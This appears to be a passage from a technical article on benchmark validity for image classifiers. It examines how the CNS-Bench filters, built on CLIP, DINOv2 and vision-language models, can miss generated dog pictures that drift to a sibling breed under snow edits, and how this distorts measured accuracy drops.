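The loss is small at low severity and then rises quickly, but the change is also hard to see at low severity. People who looked at a sample of the finished benchmark could clearly see the change in only 24% of pictures at severity 1.0, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2.0 and 84% at 2.5. A tester who wants obvious snow therefore has to use the severities where the generator most often loses the object.

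At severities 2.0 and 2.5, the loss of class is larger than the accuracy drop the benchmark is meant to measure. ResNet-50's accuracy on the filtered benchmark fell by 11 and 18 points respectively, averaged over all 14 changes. In the labelled pool, 16% and 29% of pictures no longer showed their class. These figures cover different changes, so we can't subtract one from the other. But without a filter, pictures that no longer show their class could account for a large part of any accuracy drop measured at high severity.

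### What the labels can miss

The table combines snow with cartoon style, and Dünkel and colleagues give no separate counts. Both start from the same unchanged picture, so half of the series, 1,483, should be snow series. At severity 2.5, 856 pictures were no longer counted. The loss from snow could be anywhere from zero, if all of these were cartoons, to 58%, if all were snow pictures, and is presumably somewhere in between.

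Some of the lost pictures were still partly recognisable. About 9% of the pool left the in-class count, but the filters' accuracy figures, discussed below, are consistent only with at most about 8% of the test pictures being out of class, and the best fit is 4%. If the filter test used the whole pool, both students must have called the remaining lost pictures "partly class". That group would probably include a retriever with a husky's ears, but also one half buried in a snowdrift.

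Nobody inspected the 2,966 images at severity 0, which serve as the baseline for the counts, because by definition they had all passed the automatic tests. If the generator had drawn a malamute instead of a Siberian husky from the start, and the classifiers had labelled it a Siberian husky, it would count as in class throughout.

CNS-Bench includes 15 dog breeds, among them the golden retriever and the Siberian husky. Some of the others are closely related, such as the whippet and the Italian greyhound. The benchmark also includes the leopard and the snow leopard, which would be another good pair for testing drift in snow. The labelled pool probably uses the same classes, since the examples in the students' instructions seem to come from the benchmark's list.

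The examples in the instructions are mostly gross failures, such as an unrecognisable saxophone and a hammerhead shark with none of a hammerhead's features. The subtlest is a ladybird with no spots, which counts as "partly class". None shows an animal that has turned into a similar one. The students saw the class name and one ImageNet photograph, and the instructions recommended an image search for unfamiliar classes. That should be enough for them to reject a husky labelled "golden retriever", but perhaps not a malamute labelled "Siberian husky".

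They also saw pictures from the same series one after another. This makes a sudden change easy to spot, but a gradual one may be harder because each dog looks much like the one before.

Automatic acceptance is safer for some breeds than for others. If a golden retriever turned into a clear husky, DINOv2's classifier would probably label it as one, and the picture would go to the students. The risk is greater when the scene is typical of the nominal breed. Two classifiers that have learned to associate snow with Siberian huskies could both label a malamute in snow as a Siberian husky, and no person would see the picture. At severity 2.5, if 2% of the automatically accepted pictures (35 pictures) had changed class in this way, the loss would be about 30% instead of 29%. This difference is small, but those 35 pictures could be a large share of all the changes between similar breeds.

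### How the filters work

The usual filter measures how closely a picture matches its class name. For a picture *I*_k at severity *k* and the prompt *p*, "A picture of a [class]", the score is the cosine of the angle between their CLIP encodings:

*A*_text = cos(CLIP_image(*I*_k), CLIP_text(*p*))

The program removes the picture if the score is below a threshold. Dünkel and colleagues noticed that this also removes many good pictures, so they combined four scores. Two are text scores, one with the prompt above and one with "A picture of a [class] in [shift]", where the shift might be heavy snow. The other two compare the picture with its own unchanged version:

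*A*_feat = cos(*F*_0, *F*_k)

Here *F*_0 and *F*_k are encodings of the pictures at severity 0 and severity *k*. One score uses CLIP encodings and the other uses DINOv2 encodings. The program removes a picture if at least two of its four scores fall below their thresholds. Each threshold was set so that its score alone would catch more than 90% of the out-of-class pictures.

| Filter | Out-of-class pictures removed | Good pictures wrongly removed | Overall accuracy |
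|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text score | 90% | 36% | 65% |
| Four scores combined | 88% | 12% | 88% |

The combined filter catches slightly fewer bad pictures but wrongly removes only a third as many good ones. It isn't clear whether Dünkel and colleagues tested the filters on the same pictures they used to set the thresholds. If they did, the rates would probably be somewhat worse on new pictures.

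### What each filter does to the drop

To see why the wrongly removed pictures matter, we can apply these rates to the earlier invented example of 1,000 edited photographs, 100 of which had drifted. Suppose also that a filter is twice as likely to remove a valid picture if the classifier mislabels it, since a dog that is hard for one model to identify is often hard for another.

| Filter | Valid pictures left | Out-of-class pictures left | Accuracy | Measured drop |
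|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 69.4% | 10.6 points |
| CLIP text score | 576 | 10 | 83.0% | −3.0 points |
| Four scores combined | 792 | 12 | 77.0% | 3.0 points |
| Perfect | 900 | 0 | 76.0% | 4.0 points |

The drop is far too large with no filter and becomes a gain with the CLIP filter. Both filters leave about the same number of out-of-class pictures, so nearly all the difference between them comes from the valid pictures they remove.

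The real results for ResNet-50 follow the same order, though the CLIP filter's error was less extreme. Accuracy was far lower on the unfiltered pictures than on the hand-labelled ones, while the drop measured with the combined filter was close to the drop on the hand-labelled pictures. ResNet-50 was also one of the classifiers that helped to accept pictures for the hand-labelled set, so that set isn't entirely independent of ResNet-50.

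The filter also changes the baseline. A ResNet-50 scored 74% in an early test on unfiltered pictures with no added change, and 91% on the finished benchmark at severity 0, though the two figures may come from different versions of the network and different pictures. The benchmark contains only series that stay valid at every severity, which make up 192,168 of the 420,000 pictures generated (46%). These seem to be unusually clear pictures, so the drop in accuracy could well be larger for an average picture.

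### Three pictures in 300

As a last check, Dünkel and colleagues had two people look at each of 300 random pictures from the finished benchmark. Three were out of class. With a sample of this size, the true share could be from 0.2% to 2.9%.

The 1% rate of out-of-class pictures is good evidence that gross failures don't explain the benchmark's results, since at that rate such pictures could add at most about one point to ResNet-50's 18-point drop at severity 2.5. But they are probably more common at high severity. The sample should contain about 50 pictures at severity 2.5, so if all three out-of-class pictures were among them, the rate there would be 6%.

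The check is much weaker for breeds. If the 15 dog classes passed the filter as often as the others, about 45 of the 300 pictures showed dogs. Even if none of those dogs had changed breed, the true rate of breed changes could still be about 6%. The seven participants had various professions, and there is no sign that any of them knew dogs well.

### Why a threshold misses a sibling class

A threshold on a picture's match with "golden retriever" shows only whether the picture is close enough to that name. To detect a change of breed, a tester needs to compare that score with the picture's score for "Siberian husky".

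Let *r* and *h* be CLIP's encodings of the two names, *m* their average and *d* half the difference between them, so that *r* = *m* + *d* and *h* = *m* − *d*. If *E* is the encoding of the picture and all the encodings have length 1, then

match with retriever = *E*·*m* + *E*·*d*

match with husky = *E*·*m* − *E*·*d*

The term *E*·*m* is large for any clear picture of a dog. Only the sign of *E*·*d* determines which of the two breeds fits better, and *E*·*d* is usually much smaller than *E*·*m* because the two breed names have so much in common.

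Suppose the threshold is 0.22 and two pictures are labelled "golden retriever" (the numbers in this example are invented). The first clearly shows a husky and has *E*·*m* = 0.26 and *E*·*d* = −0.02. It matches "golden retriever" at 0.24, so the filter keeps it, although it matches "Siberian husky" better, at 0.28. The second shows a golden retriever half hidden by snow and has *E*·*m* = 0.20 and *E*·*d* = 0.01. It matches "golden retriever" at 0.21, so the filter removes it, although the label is correct and the match with "Siberian husky" is weaker, at 0.19.

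A filter could therefore do well in tests on gross failures and still miss most breed changes. In the example above, if the out-of-class pictures were all huskies, so that the combined filter caught only 30% of them, the measured drop would be 7.5 points instead of 3.0, while the true loss would still be 4.0.

Vendrow and colleagues set their class threshold by measuring how well CLIP matched ImageNet's validation photographs of a class to the class name. They put the threshold at the 20th percentile, which is around the tenth-lowest score with 50 photographs per class. This adjusts the threshold to how well CLIP matches each name to its photographs, but it doesn't use photographs of other classes. If more than a fifth of a class's photographs really show a sibling class, as with ImageNet's black-footed ferrets, the threshold may be low enough for images of the sibling to pass.

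To check whether a golden retriever filter catches images that have drifted to Siberian husky, a tester can run it on ImageNet's 50 validation photographs of huskies. If 40 of them pass, the filter is nearly useless against that change, however accurate it is on unrecognisable saxophones. The tester can also replace the filter's threshold with a comparison, keeping an image only if it matches its labelled breed better than any sibling breed.

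Comparing a changed picture with the original looks more promising than comparing it with a class name, because the reference is the particular dog. But adding snow lowers the similarity score even if the dog hasn't changed, so a single score doesn't show whether the snow or a change in the dog is responsible. Cutting the dogs out of both pictures before comparing them would help.

### When CLIP both steers and checks

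Stable Diffusion also relies on CLIP, so a CLIP filter may make the same mistakes. Suppose 10% of a generator's pictures show the wrong breed, and a filter misses 10% of those when its errors are unrelated to the generator's. About 1% of all the generated pictures would then show the wrong breed and still pass the filter. If the errors have a common cause, such as a link between snow and huskies in the training captions, the filter might miss half of the wrong breeds, and 5% of all the pictures would be wrong and still pass.

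The second text score in CNS-Bench may be especially prone to this problem. It is higher for pictures that match "a golden retriever in heavy snow", so husky features could raise it, as they could in LANCE's CLIP check. Dünkel and colleagues added DINOv2, which was trained without captions, because CLIP reproduces biases in its training data. DINOv2 can still associate dogs with backgrounds, but it is less likely to repeat mistakes that come from the wording of captions.

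They don't claim that this solves the problem. They caution that they can't always attribute a failure to the change they requested, and that remains true after filtering, even for pictures whose class is right.

### When the tested model filters its own test

Testing is most clearly circular when a tester keeps only the pictures that ResNet-50 labels correctly and then reports ResNet-50's accuracy on them. That accuracy is always 100%, regardless of how the snow affects the pictures. Models that make similar mistakes also score too well. Dünkel and colleagues avoid this for ordinary classifiers by leaving models trained on ImageNet out of the filter.

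But they also test versions of CLIP and DINOv2, the two models the filter uses. The table shows a few of their results at severity 2.5, averaged over all 14 changes.

| Classifier | Accuracy at severity 0 | Drop at severity 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 87% | 5 points |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 | 87% | 6 points |
| DINOv2, ViT-L | 92% | 6 points |
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 87% | 10 points |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93% | 13 points |
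| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 81% | 14 points |
| ResNet-50 | 91% | 18 points |

CLIP and DINOv2 models had the smallest drops. Some of this advantage could be circular, because the filter removes pictures that CLIP or DINOv2 scores as unlike their class, and a CLIP or DINOv2 classifier is likely to get those pictures wrong. This circularity can't be the whole explanation, since the ResNet-50 version of CLIP lost 14 points. CLIP and DINOv2 also learned from much larger and more varied collections of pictures than ImageNet, which may well have made them more robust. Scoring all the models on a random sample checked by people, with no automatic filter, would show how much of the advantage is real.

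The same worry applies to newer benchmarks labelled by large models. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, warn that such a benchmark may measure agreement with the labelling model instead of real ability. They relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong.

Their results show how a classifier can inherit labelling errors. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, had the best accuracy on the corrected labels, 91.4%, but scored only 35.6% on the 2,763 images whose single correct label differed from the original. GPT-5.4, a general model that reads images and text, scored 77.6% overall but 46.1% on those images. Models trained on ImageNet's labels therefore seem worse at detecting errors in them. The difference may be smaller on edited pictures, where the errors come from a generator.

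### Asking a vision-language model

Many recent projects replace the similarity score with a question to a vision-language model. *SafeFix* (2025), a method for repairing classifiers with generated training pictures, asks two such models whether the object in each picture is "labeled" with the original class, and keeps the picture only if both answers are yes. The question has the same weakness as a threshold, because it doesn't mention sibling classes.

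Yes-or-no questions may also make wrong answers more likely. *Pristine Models* (2026), which uses a vision-language model to check whether generated pictures contain restricted concepts, reports that asking about one category at a time biased the model towards saying yes. The researchers switched to listing all the categories at once, told the model to select none by default, and made it justify each one it chose. They don't say how large the bias was, and their categories are much broader than breeds.

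Some instructions to the checking model make the problem worse. In *VisionFoundry* (2026), which generates training pictures for vision-language models, the checking model decides whether a picture matches a statement overall, "ignoring minor details". That is sensible if the statement says that a dog is to the left of a chair, but if it says that the dog is a malamute, minor details are what distinguish it from a Siberian husky.

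The multiple-choice tests by Kisel and colleagues suggest how badly a model can do when the right answer isn't among the options. When the other options were random classes, GPT-4o chose the original label for 99.6% of a sample of 625 images, or all but two or three. But relabelling had rejected the original label for 55 of those images, so GPT-4o must have chosen the rejected label for at least 52 of them.

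In a further test, GPT-4o had to choose between the original label, the corrected label and two random classes. On the 36 images that had one corrected label, it chose that label only 52% of the time. A drifted picture presents a similar choice, between its nominal label and the breed it now shows. But the sample is small, the images come from many kinds of class, and some of the corrected labels may be wrong.

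Given a longer list of options, models sometimes answer with a name that isn't on it. When Kisel and colleagues supplied all 1,000 class names, GPT-4o did this for 5.3% of images and LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, for 26.8%. On images with no ImageNet class in them, the figures were 16.4% and 42.5%. These answers are worth keeping, because a name from outside the list may be a sign that the object has changed into something unexpected. Kisel and colleagues also found that accuracy depended on how many images they sent at once and in what order, so it is safer to send each dog image separately.

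### How well the models know breeds

*Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) describes a test closer to the breed problem. Fifteen fairly small models answered multiple-choice questions with five options about ImageNet, flowers, food and the 37 cat and dog breeds of Oxford-IIIT Pet. The four wrong options for each picture were the incorrect labels that a version of CLIP scored as most similar to it, so a question about one breed would usually offer similar breeds.

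Most of the models did clearly worse than the image encoders inside them. Molmo averaged 68.4% over the four datasets, while its CLIP encoder scored 86.7% by choosing the option that best matched the image. Even the best model, Qwen2-VL, was 4.6 points behind its encoder. For models of this size, a tester would get better answers from the encoder alone, provided she uses it to compare sibling classes rather than just applying a threshold.

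A model's score on general questions about images is also a poor guide to how well it makes these finer distinctions. CogVLM and a version of LLaVA-NeXT both scored about 48% on general questions, but 77.3% and 58.1% respectively on the finer distinctions. Ghosh and colleagues tested different components and found that a better language model improved both scores about equally. A better image encoder mainly helped with the finer distinctions, and only if the model had first been trained to connect the encoder to the language model.

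*Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2025) reports that encoders trained to tell pictures apart, such as DINOv2 and relatives of CLIP, separate similar classes better than encoders trained to reconstruct pictures or generate text. A 2026 benchmark with the same title concludes that large vision-language models are still inadequate at fine-grained recognition. It finds several causes, including a weak link between visual features and class names, and patchy knowledge of some categories.

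None of these studies gives a separate score for dog breeds in snow, and newer models may do better. A tester can check a model with real photographs of golden retrievers and huskies, some in snow and some on grass. If the model labels 2% of the retrievers on grass as huskies but 10% of those in snow, it has learned the same association between snow and huskies as the generator, and the tester would have to hide the background before using the model.

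Combining two models reduces some errors, but not mistakes that both models make. To estimate how many labels are wrong in other test sets, Volkov and colleagues look at images on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2, a newer relative of CLIP, give the same answer. They use CounterAnimal, a robustness test made of animal photographs, and ImageNet images from the same classes. The shared answer differed from the corrected labels on 1.95% of the ImageNet images and from the given labels on 4.76% of the CounterAnimal images. They attribute the excess, about 293 images, to wrong labels in CounterAnimal. This calculation assumes that the two models make shared mistakes equally often on both sets. That assumption could easily fail on edited pictures, because both models might call a real retriever in snow a husky.

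### Finding the step where the breed changes

The series in CNS-Bench could show whether a classifier failed before or after the dog changed. Dünkel and colleagues define a classifier's *failure point* as the lowest severity at which it gives the wrong class:

failure point = min{*s* : *f*(*X*(*s*)) ≠ *c*}

where *X*(*s*) is the picture at severity *s*, *f* is the classifier and *c* is the nominal class. A breed expert could find a drift point in the same way, as the lowest severity at which the dog is no longer the nominal breed. If the classifier fails at 1.5 and the dog changes at 2.0, the failure is real. If both happen at 2.0, the classifier may simply have noticed the change.

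The filtered benchmark leaves out many of the series that would be most useful here, but Dünkel and colleagues have published their sliders, so a tester can regenerate the missing ones. Fifty snow series for each of the 15 breeds would be 4,500 pictures. An expert could look first at the picture at severity 2.5 in each series, and check the earlier ones only if the dog's breed had changed.
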